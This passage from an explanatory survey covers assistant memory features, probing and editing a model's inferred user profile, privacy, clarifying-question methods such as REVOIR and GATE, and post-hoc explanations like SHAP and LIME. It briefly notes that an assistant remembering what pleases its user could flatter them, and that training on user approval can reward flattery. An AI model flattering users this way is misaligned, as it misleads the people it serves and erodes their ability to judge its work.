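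The simulated developers may have been easier to learn from than real ones. GPT-5 had rewritten their past messages to fit their profiles, which probably made their preferences more consistent than in ordinary records. The satisfaction scores also need careful interpretation. With Claude Sonnet 4, cases where the agent failed but the simulated user was very satisfied rose from 8.8% to 21.5% when the second agent was added. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the simulated users were rewarding careful investigation and clear communication. Still, a system that remembers what pleases its user could also use that to flatter them.

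In a three-week study, 17 professional developers used the system for their own work. The second agent made 174 suggestions over 209 sessions, and the developers could accept, modify or reject each one. They accepted 74.1% in full and another 12.1% in part.

This study had no control group, so it can't show whether the developers worked faster or wrote better code. It also doesn't show how much the user model contributed to the acceptance rate. One of the suggestions was to add tests for a new function, which many developers would accept from an agent that knew nothing about them. Suggestions did worse when the request was extremely vague. In a sample of 50, successful suggestions usually had a stated confidence of 90–95%, while failed ones often had lower confidence, such as 70%. An agent could perhaps use its confidence to decide when to ask the developer a question instead of making a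 suggestion.

### Memory in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

Consumer assistants now keep similar profiles. ChatGPT's memory started in April 2024 as a list of facts that users told it to save, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. Since a redesign in June 2026, ChatGPT has kept a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel that it updates in the background.

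According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a user can open a summary of ChatGPT's memory, highlight a passage and type a correction. Suppose the summary contains the line "travels light and prefers the cheapest fare", which ChatGPT wrongly inferred from the user's choice of fare. The user can write that they normally bring a suitcase. They could also select "Don't mention this again", but that only makes ChatGPT less likely to refer to the information and doesn't delete its source.

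ChatGPT may also list sources below a reply, such as a past chat, a file or an email that it used to personalise the answer. If a flight recommendation looks odd, the user may be able to find the past chat that influenced it and mark that chat as not relevant. However, OpenAI says that the summary can leave out details and that the sources may not show everything that shaped a reply.

Deleting a fact is harder than correcting it, because it may be stored in several places. The user has to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and any copies in the summary, files or connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

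Claude's memory is a set of short files sorted by topic. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that users can read, edit or delete each file, and that a correction, such as a company's new name, applies to every later conversation. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two ways to turn the memory off. Pausing it keeps the files but stops Claude from using or adding to them, while resetting it deletes them permanently.

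Claude, like ChatGPT, keeps memories that came from a chat even after the user deletes the chat. On paid plans Claude can also search old chats, so it could still come across a statement that the user has since corrected in a file. Google offers similar controls for Gemini, as *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* (Campbell, 2026) reported in November.

A correct entry is useful only if the assistant acts on it. The Decoder reports that ChatGPT's success rate at taking personal preferences into account rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. Even at the higher rate, a user who has corrected their profile may still need to check that the assistant applied the correction, for example in its next booking.

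### Reading and changing a chatbot's internal guesses

The memory controls in these products change text, but in 2024 Yida Chen, Aoyu Wu and others built a dashboard that let people see and change a chatbot's internal representation of them. The researchers trained probes to estimate the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama 2 Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters. The dashboard displayed these estimates during the conversation. If the user changed one, the program shifted the activations towards the new value, which could change the next reply.

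People who tried the dashboard generally liked seeing the estimates. It helped them notice biased answers and feel more in control. Their reactions show that such a display can be useful, but not that the estimates accurately described what was happening inside the chatbot.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked how much the probes' accuracy proves. The published probes identified the four attributes correctly 94–98% of the time, but a simple classifier that used only the wording of the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-played and written to reveal the attribute, so the activations could add little. Garg concludes that these scores neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

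Changing the activations and watching the replies is a more direct test. Chen, Wu and colleagues did this with several open chatbots in *What Kind of User Are You?*, a follow-up by the dashboard's designers. They found directions in the activations that corresponded to the same four attributes, and shifting the activations along them changed the style and content of the replies. This is better evidence that the chatbots use something like a user model.

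Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, developed a method that relies less on staged conversations:

1. A model reads a conversation, mostly from collections of real chats and adversarial prompts, and answers multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether their income is low, middle or high. The probabilities it gives to the answers count as its beliefs.
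2. A small program compresses the model's activations from that conversation into 128 numbers.
3. A second program inserts those numbers into a copy of the model that has not seen the conversation.
4. Training adjusts both programs until the copy answers the questions in the same way as the original.

The 128 numbers must then contain most of what the model needs to answer questions about the user. Researchers can both read and change these numbers. In one example, changing the inferred income from middle to low made the model recommend cheaper travel. The model's guess about whether the user means harm also affects whether it refuses a request.

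Holmov and colleagues found that probes can fail badly on conversations unlike those they were trained on. For Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on explicit statements about the user scored 0.99 on similar statements, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on that same task. The researchers didn't test the dashboard's probes, but those were also trained on conversations in which users made their attributes obvious, so they may have the same weakness.

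Editing the internal model is also imprecise. When Holmov and colleagues tried to change one of Llama's beliefs, its answers about that attribute switched 78% of the time, but its answers about other attributes also switched, 37% of the time on average. A user who corrected the model's guess about their income might unknowingly change its guess about their education or politics. Editing a sentence in a memory file could have side effects too, but the user can read the rest of the file.

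*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, 2025) replaces fixed probes with a more flexible tool, a trained assistant that reads another model's activations and can accurately report hidden attributes of the user. A tool like this might one day let people ask what a chatbot assumes about them, although it would have to distinguish the chatbot's assumptions from facts obvious in the text.

### Privacy

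*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about 80 users, who requested their data under European privacy law and donated it to researchers. Only 4% of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About 28% contained personal data, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's goals or fear of failure. For 35% of the users, the memories included health information, although OpenAI's policy was not to save sensitive details unless the user asked.

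Some of these figures sound worse than they are. A name counts as personal data, and 84% of the memories were based directly on what the user had said, so most were not guesses. GPT-4o labelled the personal data, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time. The data also predate ChatGPT's 2026 redesign. Still, people may tell a chatbot about an illness without expecting it to save that information.

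Anthropic leaves sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics out of Claude's memory unless the user opts in. Claude then displays a notice each time it saves such information. It never saves certain information, such as government ID numbers or immigration status. Under this default, a user with a gluten allergy has to mention it again whenever they ask for recipes. Where the memory is kept matters too. Zhou and colleagues suggest that ToM-SWE's second agent could keep its records on the developer's own computer while the coding agent runs elsewhere.

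These measures limit what a system stores, but do little about what it can infer. As *Language Models Model Us* argues, users may not want a model to routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or beliefs, whoever then uses the information. A model can make such inferences even if users tell it nothing personal. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, used language models to infer people's interests, values and personality from how they browsed Amazon. In the researchers' tests, these profiles matched or outperformed profiles based on interviews and surveys. Turning memory off protects someone from a permanent record, but an assistant can still make guesses about them and use those guesses within a single conversation.

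Dash and colleagues propose a tool that warns users what a message might reveal before they send it and suggests different wording. More than 94% of the reworded messages prevented the sensitive inference while keeping the user's intent. They developed the tool with models that reproduced ChatGPT's memories only roughly, so it may work less well in practice.

### Stereotyped guesses

When a conversation contains little evidence about the user, a model may fill the gaps with a stereotype. Holmov and colleagues averaged three models' representations of users and found that the "default user" was male, European and middle-income in all three. The models' confidence in these assumptions was fairly low, and the chats used in the experiment probably influenced them. Even so, a woman in Lagos who asks for holiday ideas without describing herself might get suggestions better suited to a man in Berlin.

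An assistant can treat a stereotype as a starting guess and correct it with evidence. Suppose it is 80% sure, based on a user's writing style, that they value price over speed. In the earlier flight calculation, a single booking of the fast flight would cut this to 35%. But the language models tested on a similar task learned much less from each choice than an exact calculation would allow. An assistant might also act on its guess by showing only cheap flights, so the user could not correct it by booking a fast one.

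Chen, Lu and others try to reduce stereotyping by making their program consider which alternatives the user saw on the page and compare several explanations for each choice. Showing users the guesses made about them also helps, because they can object to "on a tight budget" in their profile but not to an assumption that exists only in the model's activations. The same is true of a guess about their expertise, which an assistant may use to decide how technical its answers should be.

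### Outdated entries

An entry that was accurate when the assistant wrote it can be wrong a month later. For example, ChatGPT might keep recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has flown home. OpenAI designed the 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory to fix this, and The Decoder reports that the memory's score for keeping information current rose from 52.2% to 75.1%.

Automatic updates work best when the user mentions the change. If someone tells Claude that a deadline has moved to September, its memory can include the new date in the next conversation. But a traveller who now flies with a small child may not think to mention it before asking for "the usual flight".

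Searching old records can also bring back a preference that the profile no longer contains. ToM-SWE keeps every past session in full, and its second agent searches them with a standard method that matches words and ignores dates. If a developer switched libraries last month, a search could return dozens of sessions with the old library and only a few with the new one. In the field study, developers could catch such a mistake because they saw each suggestion before the coding agent used it. However, every suggestion interrupted them, including the 74% that they accepted unchanged.

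## When an assistant should ask, act or wait for a correction

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on preference data that developers collect before they release a model, and the model then stays the same until they retrain it. Continuous elicitation means getting information from a particular user throughout a task and using it immediately. Training data can show that most people like direct flights, but only the user can say whether they would accept a stop in Madrid this Wednesday to save €90.

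At each point an assistant can ask, act on its best guess, or act and rely on the user to correct it. Every question takes some of the user's time, and a wrong guess may be easy to fix.

### What different kinds of feedback reveal

Users give feedback even when nobody asks them a question:

| Signal | What it reveals | What it should usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | What the user says they want on one point | The current reply, and sometimes a memory |
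| Acceptance | The result was good enough, or the user didn't check it | The current task |
| Edit | What the user wanted instead, but often not why | The current reply, and a memory if similar edits recur |
| Correction | That the assistant got something wrong, and often what | The current reply, and a memory if it applies to later tasks |
| Silence | Very little, since the user may agree, be busy or have given up | Usually nothing |

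Developers can also add any of these signals, including users' reactions to a proposal, to the data for later training. Training a model on users' approval can reward it for flattery.

Deciding how far a piece of feedback applies is harder. If a user says "make this one shorter" about an email, the assistant should shorten that email but probably shouldn't keep all future emails short. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, therefore tries not to store corrections permanently if they matter only for the current task. *Promptile* (2026), which saves reusable parts of people's prompts, waits until a user has repeatedly rewritten a certain kind of preference, then stores the new wording and suggests it first in similar situations.

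A correction can fix an answer without explaining what to remember. For example, "No, the fare with a suitcase" fixes one booking, while "always check the luggage rules for me" also tells the assistant what to do next time. *AdaMem* (2026) tests both kinds of correction. In one case, the user gives the right answer and states what the agent should keep track of. In the other, the user gives only the right answer, and the agent has to work out what to track from the pattern of questions and corrections.

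An assistant can easily read too much into a user's acceptance of its proposal. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) compares users who explicitly agree to a proposal with users who accept it only implicitly. On average, three memory systems stored explicit agreement as a general preference 75% of the time and implicit agreement 35% of the time. But one system, LangMem, stored a general preference 79% of the time after implicit agreement and 77% when the user hadn't taken up the proposal at all.

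### GATE and open-ended questions

Language models made it practical to ask users about their preferences in ordinary language. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, calling their approach generative active task elicitation (GATE).

With GATE, a language model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question for the user. For example, a user who enjoys articles about tennis might want news of professional tournaments or advice on their serve, so the next question could be which of these they want. Earlier methods were flexible or interactive, but not both. People who write a prompt can say anything, but they have to think of everything themselves. In active learning, a program picks the examples it would learn the most from, but the user can only label them.

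Li and colleagues tested ways for GPT-4 to learn the preferences and judgements of 388 participants. The model had five minutes to learn which articles a person would read, when they thought it was ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a website should accept. GPT-4 asked some participants open-ended questions, asked others yes-or-no questions and invented cases for others to judge. The rest wrote a prompt or, in the article task, labelled existing examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's answers.

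In the article task, open-ended questions worked significantly better than labelled examples. Yes-or-no questions beat written prompts in all three tasks, although the bread task had too few participants to be sure of that result. GATE beat written prompts in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Participants generally found GATE no more mentally demanding than writing a prompt.

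The email task shows why people need to be asked questions. GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' written prompts than with no information about the participants. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but then accepted one that ended in ".edu", which they hadn't thought of until they saw it.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the conversations had changed what people wanted. Participants who had talked to GPT-4 judged the new cases much like those who had written prompts, so there was no sign of a shift, at least after five minutes.

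In these experiments, GPT-4 kept asking questions until time ran out, whereas an ordinary assistant has to decide whether the next question is worth the user's time.

### Assistance games

The assistance games mentioned earlier, which Hadfield-Menell and others proposed in 2016, offer a way to think about whether to ask, act or wait. The person and the machine take turns acting and receive the same reward, but only the person knows the objective. Finishing quickly or winning approval therefore increases the machine's reward only if it also helps the person. The machine should ask a question when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the time and effort the question takes.

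This idea forms the basis of a system for conversations built by Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. In their version, the user makes a request with some intent, θ, that the request only partly reveals. The assistant can ask questions or act, and the user can answer, correct the assistant or end the conversation. The shared reward is:

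reward = G(final result, θ) − C(messages and actions)

G measures how well the result fits the user's intent, and C measures the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers or receiving the wrong result. The user can set how much each burden counts, so someone in a hurry can make questions count more heavily.

Most earlier research on clarification assumed that the conversation ends once the assistant acts. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also consider conversations in which the user can reply with a correction. In those conversations, acting also gives the assistant information, so it can be a better choice than asking.

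The game fixes the user's intent before the conversation starts, so it doesn't cover preferences that form only when the user sees the options.

### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning, is the program that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues wrote to play this game. It uses a language model for each step and requires no extra training. Before each reply, it does the following:

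1. **Estimate the user's intent.** The language model lists several things the user might mean and rates how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR turns these ratings into weights that add up to 1. The weights stand in for an exact calculation with Bayes' rule, which would need a list of every possible intent.
2. **Estimate the value of asking.** The model drafts several questions. For each one, it imagines how a user with each intent would answer, updates the weights, and estimates how good its action would then be. REVOIR averages the results and subtracts the cost of reading the question and writing the answer.
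3. **Estimate the value of acting.** The model drafts an action and scores it against each possible intent, and REVOIR takes the weighted average. If the user can make corrections, it adds the expected benefit of a second attempt, minus the cost of writing the correction.
4. **Choose.** REVOIR asks its best question if the value of asking is higher. Otherwise it acts.

The comparison in the last step depends on the value of information. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define this for a single question as:

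value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

An assistant should ask if this value is greater than the cost of asking.

### A worked example

Suppose a user types "book my usual flight to Lisbon". From past trips, the assistant estimates a 60% chance that they mean the evening flight and a 40% chance that they mean the morning one. The right flight is worth 10 points to the user and the wrong one 0. Answering a question subtracts 1 point, and correcting a wrong booking subtracts 2.

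| | The user can't correct a mistake | The user can correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Book the evening flight now | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (10 − 2) = 9.2 |
| Ask first, then book | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the ticket is non-refundable, the answer improves the expected result from 6 to 10. This gain of 4 exceeds the burden of asking, which is 1, so the assistant should ask. If the user can easily change the booking, the assistant should book the evening flight and wait for a correction. A question places a burden of 1 on every user, but only 40% of users have to make a correction, which is a burden of 2, so the average burden of waiting is 0.8.

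The second result holds only narrowly. If a correction subtracted 3, acting would yield 8.8 and asking would be better. The calculation also assumes that the user always notices a wrong booking. If they notice only some of the time, acting yields 6 plus 3.2 times the share of mistakes they catch, so it beats asking only if they catch more than 15 mistakes in 16.

The user's answer can also be wrong. If it pointed to the right flight only 90% of the time, asking would yield 9 − 1 = 8, which is still better than 6 for a ticket that nobody can change.

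### Why a question can remove uncertainty and still be worthless

A simpler approach is to ask the question that would most reduce the assistant's uncertainty. Researchers call this reduction the information gain and often measure it in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The shopping system described earlier, which asked yes-or-no questions about ten products, chose its questions this way. Uncertainty was a reasonable guide there because each product was a different goal.

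The amount of uncertainty a question would remove can be a bad guide to whether to ask it when different intents call for the same action. Suppose an assistant is booking a flight to Lisbon and considers it equally likely that the trip is for work or for pleasure, but the same flight is best either way. It is also 90% sure that the user isn't bringing a suitcase. A fare that fits the user's luggage is worth 10, and one that doesn't is worth 0. Asking about the purpose of the trip removes one bit of uncertainty but doesn't improve the expected result. Asking about the suitcase removes only 0.47 bits but raises the expected result from 9 to 10.

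A question can improve an assistant's choice of action only if some answer would change that choice. Before the user answers, the assistant's updated probabilities, averaged over all the possible answers, equal the ones it already has, so asking doesn't change the expected result of any fixed action. If the assistant updates correctly and then picks the best action, asking can't make things worse on average unless the question itself takes time or effort. When it does, and no answer could change the action, that time or effort is wasted.

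To test how much this matters, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built a second version of REVOIR that optimizes for certainty instead of a good result. They compared the two on ambiguous factual questions, using a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The original version's best correctness score was 0.553 out of 1, with 5.6 questions per conversation. The second version never scored above 0.540, although it asked up to 9.1 questions. The difference in correctness is small, so the original's main benefit was that users had fewer questions to answer.

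### REVOIR's results with simulated users

The larger gains came on ADAPT, a benchmark in which an agent does cooking tasks in a simulated home. The user has hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B and measured the share of preferences that the agent satisfied. The "familiar" users below are those whose profiles also appeared in a method's training data or examples:

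| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| Decides by ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 36.1% | 36.8% | about 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 44.1% | 42.9% | about 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | about 22 |
| REVOIR without examples | 51.5% | 49.5% | about 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other users | 58.8% | 56.0% | about 2 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

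REVOIR with examples satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with about 44% for the fine-tuned policy, and asked about one fifth as many questions. An agent that knew every preference satisfied only 65.5%, so much of the remaining shortfall probably comes from failing to carry out the cooking plan rather than from misunderstanding the user.

The improvement also depended on how the assistant tracked preferences, not just on the decision rule. The REVOIR results in the table come from a version that tracks each preference separately. Another version, which kept a list of complete sets of preferences, satisfied only 33–36% of preferences without examples, about the same as ordinary reasoning. Calculating the value of a question seems to help only if the assistant has a good estimate of what the user might want.

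On the factual questions, REVOIR was the only method that asked fewer questions when users could correct it. At the largest budget for message length, its average fell from 5.6 questions per conversation to 2.6, with 1.3 corrections and about the same correctness. A method that kept asking until it was confident enough asked more questions when users could correct it, rising from 3.9 to 9.9, with 2.0 corrections.

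An assistant can sometimes answer an ambiguous question by covering several interpretations, without asking or guessing which one the user meant. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed the actors from several versions of the film. With some reasoning enabled, its direct answers of this kind scored higher than every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise long answers. This works for a fact about a film, but not for a task such as booking a flight, where the assistant has to choose one option.

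Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user by asking nine people to read conversations and say whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but with only 8 of its 18 rejections. In most of these disagreements, the answer looked fine but didn't fit what the user was supposed to mean. Real users might therefore let some wrong answers stand, which would make corrections less reliable than they are in the simulation.

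REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question whose answer is useless in itself but would lead to a much better question.

### Models that recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

Most assistants don't run a calculation like this. They decide whether to ask as part of writing a reply, and they usually just answer. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, May 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because several films have had that character.

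When Su and Cardie asked models whether questions were ambiguous, most of the models correctly identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. But when given the same questions to answer, the models nearly always answered directly. Even the Claude models, which asked for clarification most often, did so on at most about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were given relevant Wikipedia passages. This gap between recognizing ambiguity and asking about it resembles the one SimpleToM found between stating what someone knows and using that information.

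The evidence that these models can recognize ambiguous questions is weaker than it looks. Most of them also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". Su and Cardie had also told the models to answer the questions, which may have made them less likely to ask for clarification. The models were old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

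Newer models still ask rarely in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave out some of their requirements. On tasks that involved finding information, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions that all the agents asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

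An assistant that doesn't ask for missing information can fail tasks it could otherwise complete. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gave models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 programming tasks with missing information. When the models were given all the information in advance, they solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software engineering tasks. When they had to decide for themselves when to ask, the best model solved only 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software engineering tasks. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) looked at 62 tasks in a simulated science laboratory that GPT-5.6 Sol completed with full instructions but failed when part of the instructions was missing or altered. In 59 of them, the model never asked a question.

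More reasoning may not make a model more likely to ask questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions when they set its reasoning effort above "low". The researchers suggest that models use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to whatever they assumed the user meant.

But models do ask in some situations. In *PersonaCUABench* tasks that involved taking an action, when the user wanted to review things first, agents asked in 78% of cases, mostly to get confirmation, compared with 16% when the user wanted the agent to go ahead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that on complex tasks, Anthropic's Claude Code stops to ask questions more often than people interrupt it. These figures don't show whether the agents ask about the right things.

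### Training a model to ask

One likely reason assistants don't ask is that training rewards good answers and gives little credit for good questions. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that adds two rewards. The first is for knowing when to ask. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to do so or for asking about a clear one. The second is for asking useful questions. A separate, unchanging copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is with and without the user's reply, and the reward increases with how much the reply raises that likelihood.

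The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way and tested it on questions about financial tables, such as a request for a company's losses that didn't say which year. The trained model asked for clarification on 87.3% of the ambiguous requests and 26.0% of the clear ones. Before this training, when the researchers only told the model that it could ask, it did so for 32.9% of the ambiguous requests and 41.0% of the clear ones, which is worse than choosing at random.

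The trained model's remaining mistakes would still annoy people. Only about 16% of the requests in this dataset were ambiguous, so roughly three in five of the model's questions would go to users whose request was already clear. GPT-4o simulated the users in both training and testing.

M R and colleagues tested their own training method with real people. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and rewarded a small model, Qwen3-8B, for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Then 76 people used the trained and untrained models to recreate a photograph, and could stop answering questions whenever they liked. With the trained model, the final descriptions and images moved about twice as far towards the original as with the untrained one. People also answered fewer questions per image (2.81 against 4.90) and finished sooner, although each question was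 about 21 words longer.

This shows that a model can learn from simulated users what to ask and then help real ones. Participants decided when to stop in this study, so it doesn't show whether the model had learned to do so. When the trained models could decide when to stop in simulations, they stopped too early and recovered 7–13 percentage points fewer of the hidden details.

It is also unclear how far such skills transfer. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask informative questions in three kinds of puzzle. It became very good at these puzzles, but when the researchers left one kind out of training, it showed little of the skill on that kind.

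### People check less after an assistant has asked them questions

All the calculations so far count only the time it takes to read and answer a question. Questions may have another drawback, which Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured in an experiment with 180 people. Each participant used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. The assistant asked half of them two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

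Each of the three decisions came with three firm requirements. The researchers had prepared the assistant's answers in advance, and these met every requirement in one decision but broke one requirement in each of the other two. In the smart-lock task, for example, the user needed the lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether they wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive. Participants could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements, which stayed on the screen.

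| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the answer | 80.7 seconds | 55.0 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Mistakes that participants pointed out | 38% | 30% |
| "The assistant understood what mattered to me" (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who had answered questions felt better understood, read for less time and accepted more faulty answers. Their reading time was about half a standard deviation shorter (d = −0.54). The difference in how many answers people accepted overall was smaller (d = 0.38). The difference in how many mistakes participants pointed out could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), so the experiment doesn't establish that questions make people worse at spotting errors.

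Participants also accepted more of the correct answers, by about the same amount. On these figures, the questions mainly made people more willing to accept whatever answer followed, and hardly changed how well they told good answers from bad ones. Some of this willingness was justified, because the answers did fit their preferences better.

The problem was worst on the topics the assistant had asked about. Participants accepted 60% of answers with a mistake on one of those topics, compared with 43% of answers with a mistake elsewhere. They pointed out 23% of the mistakes on those topics and 37% of the others. Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question about a topic makes it feel settled. For example, someone who has just said they want to install the lock themselves sees that the assistant listened, and may not check the delivery date.

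Another possible explanation is that people skim an answer that visibly matches what they asked for. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the assistant that asked questions also gave more personal answers. The decisions also had no real consequences for the participants, and people might check more carefully when spending their own money.

These results lower the estimated value of both acting and asking in the Lisbon example. If users reject only 61% of wrong bookings, the share of faulty answers rejected by the group without questions, booking at once and waiting for a correction yields about 8 instead of 9.2. If one answer in ten contains an unrelated mistake that lowers its value by 10, and a question makes users 13 percentage points more likely to accept that mistake, asking loses 0.1 × 0.13 × 10 = 0.13 and yields about 8.9. The numbers are only illustrative, and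 a wrong flight may be easier to notice than a late delivery. Still, careless checking seems to be a stronger argument against relying on corrections than against asking questions.

Zheng and colleagues propose three remedies but have not tested them. The first is to show users which parts of an answer reflect their preferences, which parts rest on assumptions, and which requirements the assistant has checked. They warn that simply marking a topic as "covered" could make people check even less.

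The second option is for the assistant to check its own answer more thoroughly on the topics it asked about, since it knows which those are. This looks the most promising because it doesn't depend on the user's attention. However, an assistant that overlooked the one-week deadline when it chose the lock might overlook it again when it checks.

The third is to prompt users to check important points after they see the answer, for example by asking them to compare the delivery date with their deadline. In earlier research, people relied less on wrong advice from AI when prompts made them stop and think, but they liked the systems that used those prompts less. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest using such prompts only where a mistake would matter, such as before the assistant buys a lock that the user can't return.

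## How tailored explanations differ from post-hoc explanations

Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should show users which parts of an answer rest on assumptions about them, which requires it to explain its choices. The best-known methods for explaining AI decisions, however, are post-hoc, which means that they explain a finished decision, usually with a separate program, and leave the system that made it unchanged. A tailored explanation depends on what the listener knows, believes and wants, and a post-hoc explanation can also be tailored.

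### One refused loan and two post-hoc explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a secret formula:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt + 4 × years of credit history

Income and debt are in thousands of pounds, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant who earns £30,000, owes £10,000 and has a five-year credit history scores 60 − 30 + 20 = 50, so the bank refuses the loan. Real credit models are more complicated, but a simple formula lets us check whether an explanation is right.

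A feature-attribution method assigns each input a share of the model's output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used method of this kind. SHAP starts from the average prediction and measures how the prediction changes as it adds the applicant's details one at a time.

The order in which the program fills in the details can matter. Suppose a different model subtracts 30 points only from applicants who have both a low income and a high debt, and hardly anyone has either. Whichever detail the program fills in second seems to cause nearly the whole drop. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it assigns about 15 points to each. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of splitting a prediction into contributions meets three conditions: the contributions sum to the prediction, a missing input contributes nothing, and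 an input's contribution never shrinks if the model is changed to rely on it more.

For a formula like the bank's, if the inputs are independent of each other, the calculation is short:

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

The table applies this to the refused loan, using invented averages. The last column shows how much each input alone would have to change for the applicant to reach 80.

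| Input | Applicant | Average | SHAP contribution | Value that would get the loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £40,000 | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | £45,000 |
| Debt | £10,000 | £8,000 | −3 × (10 − 8) = −6 | £0 |
| Credit history | 5 years | 9 years | 4 × (5 − 9) = −16 | 12.5 years |

The average applicant scores 92, and the three contributions bring that down to 50.

The last column contains the material for a counterfactual explanation, which describes how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give another result. The standard example, from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, is an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. That is also true here. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model's weights fixed and searches for the altered application x′ that makes this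 sum as small as possible:

λ × (model's output for x′ − desired output)² + distance between x and x′

Here x is the real application, and the program raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating the distance by dividing each change by how much that input typically varies between people, then adding up the results. If income typically varies by £10,000, debt by £5,000 and credit history by four years, the three changes in the table have distances of 1.5, 2 and about 1.9. The program therefore reports an income of £45,000. If debts typically varied by £8,000, the distance for debt would be 1.25, and the program would suggest paying off the debt instead.

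The counterfactual can depend heavily on how the designer measures distance. When Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small network that predicted law students' grades, one measure of distance produced a counterfactual student with a previous grade average of −1.6, while another kept the averages realistic. The counterfactuals also changed the race of every black student, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. Counterfactuals that left race unchanged would not have shown that the predictions were independent of race, because a counterfactual describes only some of the facts that a decision depends on.

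SHAP and the counterfactual are both accurate about the loan, but SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the prediction, while the counterfactual identifies a change that would lead to a different decision. Debt has the smallest SHAP contribution because the applicant owes only slightly more than average, yet paying it off would reverse the decision. An applicant who read only the list of contributions might conclude that the debt hardly mattered.

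Neither explanation requires the reader to see the formula. LIME, an earlier method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is an especially clear example. It creates many altered copies of a case, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. Developers can use LIME to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that was 94% accurate at telling texts about Christianity from texts about atheism, and found that the program relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which appeared almost exclusively in the atheism examples.

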